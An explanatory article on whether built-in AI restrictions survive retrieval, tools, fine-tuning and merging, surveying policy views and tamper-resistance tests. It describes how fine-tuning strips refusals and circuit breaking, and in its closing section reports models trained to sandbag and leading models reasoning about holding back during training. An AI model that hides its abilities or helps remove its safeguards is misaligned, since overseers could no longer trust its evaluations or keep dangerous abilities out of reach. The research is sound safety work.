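# Whether built-in restrictions on AI systems survive tools, plug-ins and fine-tuning

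## What counts as a built-in restriction and what can be added to a model

A built-in restriction limits what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can or will do, and is part of the model itself rather than the software or rules around it. Developers can leave a subject out of the training data, train the finished model to lose an ability, or train it to refuse certain requests. These restrictions often cover subjects where helping the wrong person could cause serious harm, such as the biology of dangerous viruses.

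People rarely use a model exactly as its developer released it. They connect it to a search engine, give it company files to read, build software that lets it carry out long tasks, or train it further for a special purpose. Any of these additions may restore a capability that the developer removed. Whether it does depends on how the developer made the restriction and on what is added, and everyday talk of "safeguards" leaves both unclear.

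### Models, weights and systems

A language model is a program that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. Each connection between units has a strength, set by a number called a weight, and a model has billions of weights. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built models to study restrictions on biology knowledge. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the weights plus a few similar numbers), which is small by current standards.

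A built-in restriction is a pattern in the model's weights, the same numbers that produce everything else the model does. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The finished file therefore contains no line that forbids a topic, so an engineer has no such rule to inspect or lock. Anything that changes the weights can change the restriction.

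Training begins with pretraining, which gives the network broad knowledge from a huge and varied body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset, such as X-ray images for a model that will assist radiologists. It is far cheaper, so people who could not afford to pretrain a model can often afford to fine-tune one. The report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model.

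The public usually encounters AI as a system, meaning one or more models joined to other components. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The same model can run in a product with strong safeguards and somewhere else with none. In its report on models with widely available weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) uses a definition of "dual-use" based on the model's abilities. A model that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons meets the definition even if users receive it with technical safeguards against that use.

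### Never learned, suppressed or declined

Suppose a developer wants a model that gives no help with specialist biology. The three broad ways to get one differ in what happens to the model's knowledge of the subject.

In data filtering, the developer removes material on an unwanted subject before training starts, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues searched documents for a list of specialist terms and kept those with fewer than two of them. Their stricter version removed all the rest, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Their two-step version passed the rest to a small classifier, a program that judged whether the text really concerned the subject. The two-step filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the harder of two test formats, where the model has to score each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better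 than chance on specialist biology. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

A claim that a model never learned something still needs checking. Filters miss some harmful documents and remove some harmless ones, and language models are surprisingly good at inferring general facts from scattered pieces. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether a dangerous ability could arise in practice from documents that each look harmless. According to the paper, filtering gives more durable results for entire fields of science or engineering than for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity.

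Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge and applies further training against it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for openly released models, presents unlearning as a method that could selectively erase knowledge or behaviour, though it calls such methods early-stage. Bengio and colleagues write of algorithms that aim to suppress harmful capabilities. "Suppress" is the safer word, as a leading technique called circuit breaking illustrates. The developer runs harmless texts and texts on the unwanted subject through the model and records its internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer. Training then keeps the activity on the harmless texts as close as possible to the original. On the unwanted texts, it pushes the activity towards a right angle with the original, so that later layers no longer receive the signal they used to produce an answer. The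 knowledge may still be in the weights, however, and suppressed abilities often come back after a little further training.

Refusal training gives a model a strong tendency to withhold harmful information that it still has and could produce. Typically, people rate the model's answers, and training then favours the kinds of answers they rated highly, including polite refusals of harmful requests. Developers often include deliberately awkward requests so that the refusals hold in unfamiliar situations.

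These can be hard to tell apart from the outside. When O'Brien and colleagues questioned their models in the ordinary way, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly ahead in the harder format. A user who gets no useful answer doesn't learn whether the ability is absent, blocked or withheld. Perhaps for this reason, the industry uses only two categories. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, groups data filtering and unlearning as "capability limitation" and distinguishes them from "behavioral alignment", which shapes how a model responds. This is a sensible way to sort restrictions by aim, but it is too coarse for judging which ones last, because filtering and unlearning can hold up very differently as soon as someone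 trains the model further.

An external safeguard, by contrast, is a limit outside the model's weights. Examples are filters that screen what users type or what the model returns, monitors that check accounts for signs of misuse, and permission systems that control which files or websites the model may reach. A filter is still external even if it is a small AI model with weights of its own, and so are standing instructions ("do not discuss this topic") that a developer puts in front of every conversation, because the restricted model's own weights would be the same without them. Most large products combine external safeguards with built-in restrictions. A developer can repair the external ones overnight without retraining anything, but anyone who runs the model on their own machines can leave them out.

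### Levels of access and kinds of addition

What someone can add to a model depends on how much of it they can reach. Bengio and colleagues rank release options by how much access they give. At the most closed level, outsiders can't use the model at all. Next comes hosted access, through a particular application only, and then access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users' own software send requests to the model. The next level is fine-tuning through an API. The customer sends in training examples, the developer's computers adjust a copy of the weights, and the customer uses the altered model without receiving the weights. Open-weight models give more access, since anyone can download, run and change the weights. The most open releases also include the training data and code, with or without conditions on their use. Theft could also give outsiders more access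 than the developer intended, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

Several additions leave the weights alone and need only ordinary use, so long as the product or API allows them:

- A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a calculator or a web browser. The model writes out a request, and other software carries it out and returns the result.
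- A plug-in is a ready-made package that connects the model to an outside service, such as a booking site or a scientific database.
- Retrieval fetches documents and places them in the model's input. Pasting an article into a chat window does the same by hand, so even hosted access is enough.
- A scaffold is software around the model that lets it plan, call tools and act over many steps. A model with a scaffold and tools is what the industry calls an agent.

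Other additions change the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, and require either the weights themselves or a service that alters them for the customer. Fine-tuning is the most familiar example. A smaller-scale alternative is an adapter, a small set of added weights that someone trains separately and then attaches. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains almost 16.8 million numbers, while a *B* and an *A* of width 16 together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. Adapters can add a restriction as well as weaken one. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, applied circuit breaking by training adapters at several layers. Merging combines the weights of two models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, so it requires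 the weight files of both models.

A developer might filter specialist biology out of a model's training data and then train the model to decline any request to act online. A model by itself only produces output, so it can't visit a website until other software passes that output to a browser. The developer's assurance that the model "takes no actions online" therefore depends partly on the trained refusal and partly on nobody having connected the model to such software.

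| Addition | Access needed | Missing biology knowledge | No actions online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Ordinary use | Untouched, unless the tool can search | Supplies the means to act; only the trained refusal remains |
| Plug-in | Ordinary use | Untouched, unless the service holds such knowledge | Supplies the means to act on one outside service |
| Retrieval | Ordinary use | Places the missing facts in the input | Untouched |
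| Scaffold | Ordinary use, usually through an API | Untouched by itself | Turns single outputs into chains of actions, once tools are present |
| Adapter | Weights, or a service that changes them | Can teach the subject | Can weaken the refusal |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a service that changes them | Can teach the subject | Can weaken the refusal |
| Merging | Weights of both models | Can bring in knowledge from the other model | Can dilute the refusal |

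Experiments directly support the retrieval row. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models biology questions with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models performed well, much like the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking did not, because that method also interferes with the use of such facts when they are supplied from outside the model. Which of the two methods restricts a model better therefore depends on what is added to it.

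The same result shows that the word "survive" is ambiguous. Retrieval leaves the filtered model's weights unchanged, so in that sense the restriction is intact, but the system as a whole answers the question. Someone worried about harm will care mainly about the system, while a developer deciding what to repair also needs to know whether the weights have changed. Claims that a restriction "held" or "failed" are hard to compare unless it is clear whether the claimant measured the weights or the system.

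### Removal on purpose and weakening by accident

Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Many more users adapt models for other purposes, such as a language with few speakers, legal drafting or medical notes, all of which Bengio and colleagues list among the benefits of open weights. Developers also keep released models up to date through repeated fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts.

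Fine-tuning can remove a restriction even when nobody intends it to. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, with no special biology content, to imitate an organisation adapting a model to its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the suppressed biology knowledge became available again. The filtered models' scores on the same subject didn't change. The experiment covered one set of fairly small models and one family of suppression methods, but the result fits earlier studies reviewed by Casper and colleagues, in which both harmless and hostile fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had seemed relatively safe. Some of these vulnerabilities appeared through developers' own fine-tuning services, so keeping a model's weights closed doesn't guarantee protection against them.

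In practice, the two cases differ in whether anyone is likely to check the restriction afterwards. A person who removes a restriction on purpose will check that it has gone. But a clinic that fine-tunes a model to write up consultations, then connects it to a library of medical journals, may have changed both columns of the table without knowing it, and has little reason to test how the model handles requests that none of its doctors would make.

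## Four views on whether built-in restrictions can last

A model can lose a restriction during ordinary work, as it might in the clinic, or because someone deliberately removes it. People who accept this still disagree about what to do. Some would give built-in restrictions little weight in safety decisions. Others would try to make the restrictions harder to remove, and others would put the limits in the system around the model. A fourth group wants developers to stop building systems that combine certain properties, so that less depends on restraining them afterwards. These views overlap, and the same writer sometimes gives arguments that support two of them.

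### Assuming that restrictions will come off

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes judging the risk of a widely available model on the assumption that "guardrails that can be removed will be removed". Aguirre is a physicist, and his book-length essay argues against building the most powerful kinds of AI. He would hold open-weight models to the same safety criteria as any others. He also expects closed models to spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure, because useful software tends to spread in the long run. A regulator who adopted his assumption would assess what a model could do without its restrictions and give the developer little credit for them. The NTIA's definition of "dual-use" already works in much the same way.

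Easy copying strengthens the argument, because a restriction has to hold in every copy of a model, and anyone who removes it from one copy can share the result. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, and they know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies of an open model. According to the same paper, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer who releases a model because its refusals did well in tests may be relying on a safeguard that the most dangerous users will avoid by using altered copies.

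Aguirre still thinks built-in restrictions can be useful. He thinks better versions of today's training methods may be enough to stop AI systems from helping someone make chemical weapons, for example, as long as the people in charge of the systems manage access responsibly. He objects to relying on those methods once anyone can modify the model. The word "removed" also fits a trained refusal better than a gap in knowledge, because somebody has to fill a gap by finding material on the subject and teaching it to the model.

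### Making removal expensive

Casper and colleagues concede that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". They still think the attempt is worthwhile. For open-weight models, the reason is that anyone who has the weights can switch off a filter that came with them. The built-in restriction is then the only technical obstacle left, and disregarding it because it is imperfect would leave none.

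People who might misuse a model differ in skill, money and patience. A person has a reason to remove a restriction only if the unrestricted model is worth more to them than the removal costs. A developer who raises that cost from $100 to $10,000 deters everyone who values the unrestricted model between those amounts, but has no effect on a well-funded group that values it at $1 million. The value of the restriction therefore depends on how many dangerous people fall between $100 and $10,000, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

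Sharing complicates a strategy of raising costs. If the first person spends $10,000 and publishes the result, and 999 others use it, the average cost is $10 and the later users pay almost nothing. The strategy therefore also needs a way to detect altered copies and slow their spread. Casper and colleagues' research agenda includes both kinds of work. It covers ways to make models more resistant, including the choice of training data, training methods that withstand tampering, and tests in which evaluators tamper with the model. It also covers staged release, which lets a developer see how people use a model before publishing the weights, and methods for tracing models in circulation.

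A restriction probably has to be built deep into a model to be hard to undo. Developers have found it hard to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. This favours keeping unwanted material out from the start, and the filtered biology models that O'Brien and colleagues built are the main evidence that this can work. In some subjects, unwanted material is harder to separate from the rest. Defensive cybersecurity draws on much of the same knowledge as offensive hacking, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit a model's hacking skills without damaging its defensive ones. They also don't know whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, will need stricter filtering. A model that learns quickly from a few documents might also be easier to re-teach, in which case restrictions would become easier to remove over time even without new methods.

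### Putting the limits around the model

Two companies can build on the same model, with any restrictions in its weights intact, and give it very different powers. One might let its agent make payments unsupervised, while the other requires an employee to approve each payment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more generally that a developer can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy needn't increase automatically with capability. A limit set this way has practical advantages over one in the weights, because the company can write it down as a rule and log whether the software followed it.

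Control over access also lets a company correct mistakes in the model itself. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. The faulty behaviour came from training, but OpenAI could remedy it this way because it controlled the computers through which people reached the model. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI couldn't have recalled. They add that a company that runs its own model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, and enforce its terms of use.

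Some limits could be built into the chips that AI systems run on. Aguirre describes specialised AI chips that would perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until a designated authority renewed the permission. Others would connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap how many could work together. A thief who copied a model's weights would still need permission to run them on such hardware. This would extend outside control to models that have left their developer's hands, but only if they need the controlled chips. Aguirre accepts that these limits will become harder to maintain as hardware improves and smaller, cheaper machines can do the same work.

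Limits built into the surrounding system depend on an operator who wants them to hold. Users who download an open-weight model run it themselves, and an open model often passes through several rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries. A cautious agent developer can't bind the next company that builds on the same model. Caution may also put a product at a commercial disadvantage. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that agent research still focuses on automation partly because standard tests measure how accurately an agent completes tasks on its own. Stopping to ask for approval doesn't improve a product's score on such tests.

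### Building without the full combination

The most far-reaching proposal is to choose what kind of system to build, so that a dangerous ability isn't waiting behind a restriction. Aguirre organises this choice around three properties, whose initials also spell AGI, the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence:

- Autonomy is independence of action. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight.
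- Generality is breadth of scope. A system has strong generality if it performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it and has a significant ability to learn new ones.
- Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are strong in all three properties. Such a system could replace people wholesale, and people would have trouble predicting or stopping what it did. A system that lacks one of the properties is easier to manage. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human but can't do anything else, and training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He argues that tools like AlphaFold, together with general systems that stay under close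 human control, could deliver most of what people want from AI, and that any further benefits that require all three properties can wait until somebody knows how to combine them safely.

He turns the scheme into rules by counting how many properties are strong. In the table, a safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.

| Strong properties | Illustration | Before training | Before deployment |
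|---|---|---|---|
| None | A simple single-purpose program | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | AlphaFold (intelligence); GPT-4 (generality) | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case |
| Two | MuZero, which learns a range of games (generality and intelligence) | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | None when he wrote, in March 2025 | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bound on major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |

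Pending an international agreement, he would prohibit models above these tiers, which are those that need more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train or run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that no one would have to prove they were at fault. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive.

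Each property suggests its own kind of limit. A sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, reduces an agent's autonomy by restricting what it can reach. Unlearning can make a model less general, and a developer can choose a less capable model when the task doesn't need a better one. A sandbox is external and unlearning is built in, so someone who accepts the whole scheme still has to decide where each limit should go.

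Additions are a problem for rules of this kind because they may change a system's class after approval. Aguirre partly addresses this in his definitions. Autonomy counts as strong if a system "can easily be made to perform" complex tasks without oversight, and a passive system has to remain passive "even under modest modification". These definitions rightly take later changes into account, but someone has to decide what counts as easy or modest. A scaffold that took a month to write in one year may be a free download in the next, and the model's classification would then change even though its weights had not.

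He doubts that the three properties can stay separate. Progress in one tends to increase the others, and it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. As possible answers, he mentions "myopic" models, deliberately trained to have a poor ability to plan, and "oracles" that answer questions but avoid those about what action to take. Both look like built-in restrictions, which would have to survive fine-tuning and scaffolds like any other. The off-switch in his top tier raises the same difficulty. He hopes that mathematical proof can one day guarantee such features, as it already can for short programs with simple properties. But a proof about one set of weights doesn't automatically cover the weights that result from further training.

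His computation limits account for additions more directly. A fine-tuned model's total includes both the original training and the fine-tuning, and an output's total includes every neural network that contributed to it. This prevents a developer from avoiding the cap by joining several smaller models, but it would do little about an addition that needs little computation. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train and someone used another 10²¹ to fine-tune it to act as an agent, the total would rise by a thousandth of one per cent.

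In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that dangerous agency needs intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, meaning that the system prefers some outcomes to others. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals and very few ways to act. One part would produce theories that explain observations, and another would use those theories to calculate the probability that *Y* is the correct answer to a question *X*. In principle, the theories determine a single correct probability, which leaves the system no room to choose a reply for its effect on the world.

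Scientist AI is a research plan, and its designers expect that people could turn it into an agent on purpose or by mistake. Someone might repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, then have outside software carry out the answers and report back the results. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that existing language models trained only to predict text have no goals of their own, but that people can use them in a goal-directed way by adding a suitable scaffold.

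Their technical remedy is to use the Scientist AI itself as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that a question or answer leads to harm, and the system would withhold the answer if the estimate passed a set threshold. They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties. The proposal therefore still relies on external safeguards, but because the guarded system has no goals, a guardrail only has to stop people from misusing it. With an agent, the guardrail may also have to stop the agent from working against it.

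### Where the views part

One dispute is whether a restricted ability is gone or only hidden. The assumption that people will remove all guardrails is strongest when the ability is still in the weights, while making them harder to remove is most promising when it isn't. The same question arises for autonomy, which is harder to think of as missing knowledge. If the ability to plan comes with general intelligence, a passive system may already have most of what makes an agent.

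Retrieval, tools or a scaffold might restore even an ability that a model lacks entirely. People who rely on filtered training data have to believe that a few documents can't replace broad knowledge of a field. Those who want to build non-agentic systems are similarly assuming that ordinary software can't easily provide the missing agency. How much such additions can restore may well differ between subjects and models.

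People who favour limits in the surrounding system also have to say who controls what others add. A company that hosts its own model can refuse a tool or inspect a customer's training examples, but nobody has that control over a model whose weights anyone can download. The disagreement is partly about how much of the world's AI will run under such control, and whether governments should use release rules or chips to keep it there.

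Researchers have no agreed measure of survival either. Casper and colleagues ask whether removal is burdensome enough to matter, while Aguirre wants guarantees for autonomous systems that include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A restriction that costs $10,000 to remove could pass the first test and fail the second. The value of a restriction also depends on how long it needs to last. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so a restriction that lasts a year might be valuable to someone who needs time to prepare defences, but of little use to someone who wants to keep the ability out of circulation permanently.

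Finally, the views differ on what can be learned from physical technology. Aguirre points to phones that install only approved operating systems and become useless to a thief, and says that such protections have generally proved quite secure. Those protections use a secret key inside the chip to tie software to a particular device. Model weights, however, are a file, and Aguirre himself says that software costs almost nothing to copy and that anyone can modify it instantly. His examples therefore support locks on the chips that run a model more directly than they support restrictions inside the model. People who cite the built-in limits of aircraft or weapons must account for the same difference.

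## How researchers test whether a restriction survives

Researchers test a built-in restriction by altering the model as a user or an attacker might and measuring how much of the restricted ability comes back. The result depends heavily on what they try, how long they try it, and how they score the answers, so two careful groups can disagree about the same model.

### Ability, attacker and budget

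To test a restriction, researchers need to define the restricted ability precisely. "Biology" is too broad, because a model that fails a quiz about viruses may still be good at spotting mistakes in a laboratory procedure.

The testers also decide what the restriction has to withstand. The attacker might be a student with one rented computer or a well-funded group with experienced engineers. There may also be no attacker, as with the clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own notes. The budget can be set in money, training examples or training steps, where a step is one round of adjusting the weights on a small batch of examples. The test measures the whole system if the altered model may use tools, and the weights if it may not.

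Whether a restriction survives a test can depend on how much training and data the attacker is assumed to have. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences against a weak attack, which used little training and few harmful examples, and a full-strength one. In the best case, a defence cut the model's harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

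### Measuring how much comes back

The testers give the same questions to three models: the original without the restriction, the restricted model, and the altered model with the addition. The restored share is the fraction of the lost ability that the addition brings back:

restored share = (altered − restricted) / (original − restricted)

Suppose the original model scores 50 per cent, the restriction lowers this to 30, and fine-tuning raises it to 45. The restriction removed 20 points and fine-tuning restored 15, so the restored share is 15/20, or 0.75. The share is 0 if fine-tuning restores none of the lost points and 1 if it restores all of them. It can exceed 1 if fine-tuning also adds abilities the original model lacked.

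Many of these tests are multiple-choice with four options, so a model that guesses every answer will score about 25 per cent. The restricted model's score of 30 per cent is therefore close to chance. If a model can answer a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Scores of 50, 30 and 45 per cent then correspond to answering about 33, 7 and 27 per cent of the questions without guessing.

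The restored share is still 0.75 after this correction, because it uses only differences between scores and the guessing floor cancels out. Some researchers instead divide the altered model's score by the original's, which is less forgiving of the floor:

| Original | Restricted | Altered | Restored share | Altered ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.60 |
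| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 30% | 55% | 1.25 | 1.10 |

In the third row, the model has lost all of its ability in the subject and regained none, but the simple ratio makes it look as if half the ability is there.

The restored share is unreliable when the restriction lowered the score only slightly. On a quiz of 100 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If the restriction lowered the score by only 2 points, the formula divides by a number that is mostly noise.

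Researchers sometimes have no unfiltered model to measure, because developers that filter their training data rarely train a second model without the filter, the way O'Brien and colleagues did. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used another OpenAI model, o4-mini, as a stand-in for a gpt-oss trained on the full data, because its general abilities were similar and its biology data had not been halved. Once the team had trained both models to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology. The halving had no clear effect, so the comparison could not test whether tools or fine-tuning restore a lost ability.

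### Trying many methods on a model that still works

TamperBench, a set of tests that Hossain and colleagues built, measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests. An automated grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

The researchers tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had extra defences against tampering. Of the nine tampering methods used, two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six trained it on harmful data, and one disturbed its internal activity while it ran. The researchers tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and method and reported the most damaging result, because a badly chosen setting can make a weak restriction look strong.

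Every model, including those with extra defences, failed against at least one method and had a worst score above 0.74. Harmless fine-tuning also made models more compliant, though by much less. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as those with 8 billion.

The researchers counted a result only if the altered model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search favoured models that agreed to everything but had become almost useless, which a grader that mainly checks for compliance can mistake for dangerous ones. One such model's score on the test fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

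Low scores can also mislead. One model with a tamper defence scored only 18 per cent on the general test before any attack. In 22 per cent of its answers, it wrote out its choice in words and left out the letter that the scoring program needed. When another AI model graded the answers by their meaning, the score rose to 24 per cent, still far below the 40 per cent or more that the other defended models reached. The defence had therefore damaged the model, but part of the apparent loss came from the scoring.

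Multiple-choice quizzes can also overstate a model's knowledge. If three of the four options are implausible, or the right one is noticeably longer than the rest, a model can pick it without knowing the subject. This is one reason to use a second format that hides the alternatives, as O'Brien and colleagues did. If fine-tuning restores a model's score on the ordinary quiz but not in the harder format, it may have taught the model only how to take quizzes.

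Hossain and colleagues tested only refusals, so their results don't show how filtered models would perform. Other researchers have made the mistake of testing a defence only against the kind of tampering it was designed to resist. According to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning remained brittle under methods that take fewer resources and involve no training.

### Following the whole curve

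Testers can also stop too early. According to a comparison by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, inventors of defences often report that a model resisted thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers try to break the same kinds of defence, the best ones last several hundred steps.

A single measurement at the end of training can hide such differences. One model might hold out for 400 steps before its restriction collapses, while another gives way after 50, and both may look the same at step 500. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure a model every 100 steps during 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning and combine the results in a "tamper resistance integral":

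TRI = ∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*) · *C*(*t*) d*t*

Here *S*(*t*) is safety at step *t*, measured as the fraction of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong. *C*(*t*) is its average score on three tests of general ability, and *T* is the length of the training run. Because the formula multiplies *S*(*t*) by *C*(*t*), a model scores high only if it is safe and useful at the same time. The published scores all lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the run.

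Suppose two models start with a safety score of 0.75, which is what guessing on the biology quiz would give, and a general ability score of 0.6. The product of the two scores is 0.45. When a model's restriction collapses, its safety score falls to 0.5 and the product to 0.30. If this happens to one model at step 400, its product averages 0.42 over the run. If it happens to the other at step 50, the average is 0.315. A test that measured only the beginning and end of the run would rate the two models equally.

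Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models, whose scores ranged from 0.145 for a model with a tamper defence to 0.358 for Microsoft's small Phi-3 model. The curves often fell and then partly recovered, which is another reason not to rely on a single measurement. However, each quiz had only 100 questions, so some of the movement may be chance.

The model in last place had an average safety of 0.917 and an average general ability of 0.144. Taken literally, this safety score means that it answered only about 8 per cent of the biology questions correctly, while guessing would have got about 25 per cent right. It probably failed to give answers that the scoring program could read, as Hossain and colleagues found with the same defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that the defence achieves safety but leaves the model unable to work properly, and the multiplication in their formula correctly put it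 last.

The rest of the ranking is harder to interpret. Eight of the 11 models, including the top two, had no special defence against tampering. The formula doesn't subtract the original model's biology knowledge, so a model can score well because it had little to begin with or because it is good at everything else. Changing one training setting also moved one model's score from 0.314 to 0.292, a larger difference than the 0.005 between third place and fifth. The integral is most useful for comparing versions of the same model, with and without a restriction, under the same attack.

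### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. They assumed the attacker could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computation, but couldn't build a model this good from scratch. They mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and training favours those that score well.

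The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity and let it use a web browser for both subjects and a command-line terminal for cybersecurity. They blocked websites with solutions to the cybersecurity exercises so that the model couldn't look up the answers.

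Biology scores rose considerably. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about 0 because it always refused, while the altered model beat the human expert benchmark. The altered model remained well below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's biology tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

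Cybersecurity scores barely changed, because the released model hadn't refused those tasks, so there was no refusal to remove, and the browser rarely helped. No model completed any of the simulated attacks on a network without hints. The team also estimated how far persistence could make up for lack of skill, and calculated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75 per cent of them. Someone working privately on their own computers could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

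The refusals failed completely in this study, but OpenAI was testing how dangerous the model would be without restrictions, and it released the model anyway. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level of risk in either subject, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. A restored share of 0.2 could be alarming in a model whose underlying ability is strong, even though a share of 1 may be tolerable in a weak one.

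Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't pretrain the model further on the documents that had been filtered out. They also compared the altered gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they had not altered in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. The comparison also becomes dated as models improve. The researchers expected that even small open-weight models could reach the "High" level if progress continued at the same pace.

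### Checking the method with a locked model

When testers find no dangerous ability in a model, either the model doesn't have it or they failed to bring it out. Researchers call the effort to bring out the most a model can do "elicitation". They can test their methods on a model they know has a hidden ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when a request contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Because they could measure the full ability by using the password, they could calculate how much of it each method failed to recover.

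For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Examples with many mistakes recovered less of the ability, no matter how many the researchers used. This could become a serious problem if a model is better than any available expert, because nobody could then write examples good enough to bring out its best work.

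Reinforcement learning can fail when all of a model's attempts are equally bad, because it works by comparing those attempts and has no better ones to favour. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid giving good answers on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on other tasks. Reinforcement learning didn't bring the abilities back, but fine-tuning on harmless worked examples quickly did. The researchers had based their biosecurity test on the gpt-oss study. If a model's scores didn't rise in such a study, that wouldn't show it lacked the ability. Nothing suggests that gpt-oss was holding back, however, and its biology scores did rise during training.

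A model might also underperform without being trained to. Jang and colleagues found that when leading models have enough information about their training, they sometimes reason explicitly about holding back. The researchers judged that the models were more able to reason about such a plan than inclined to carry it out.

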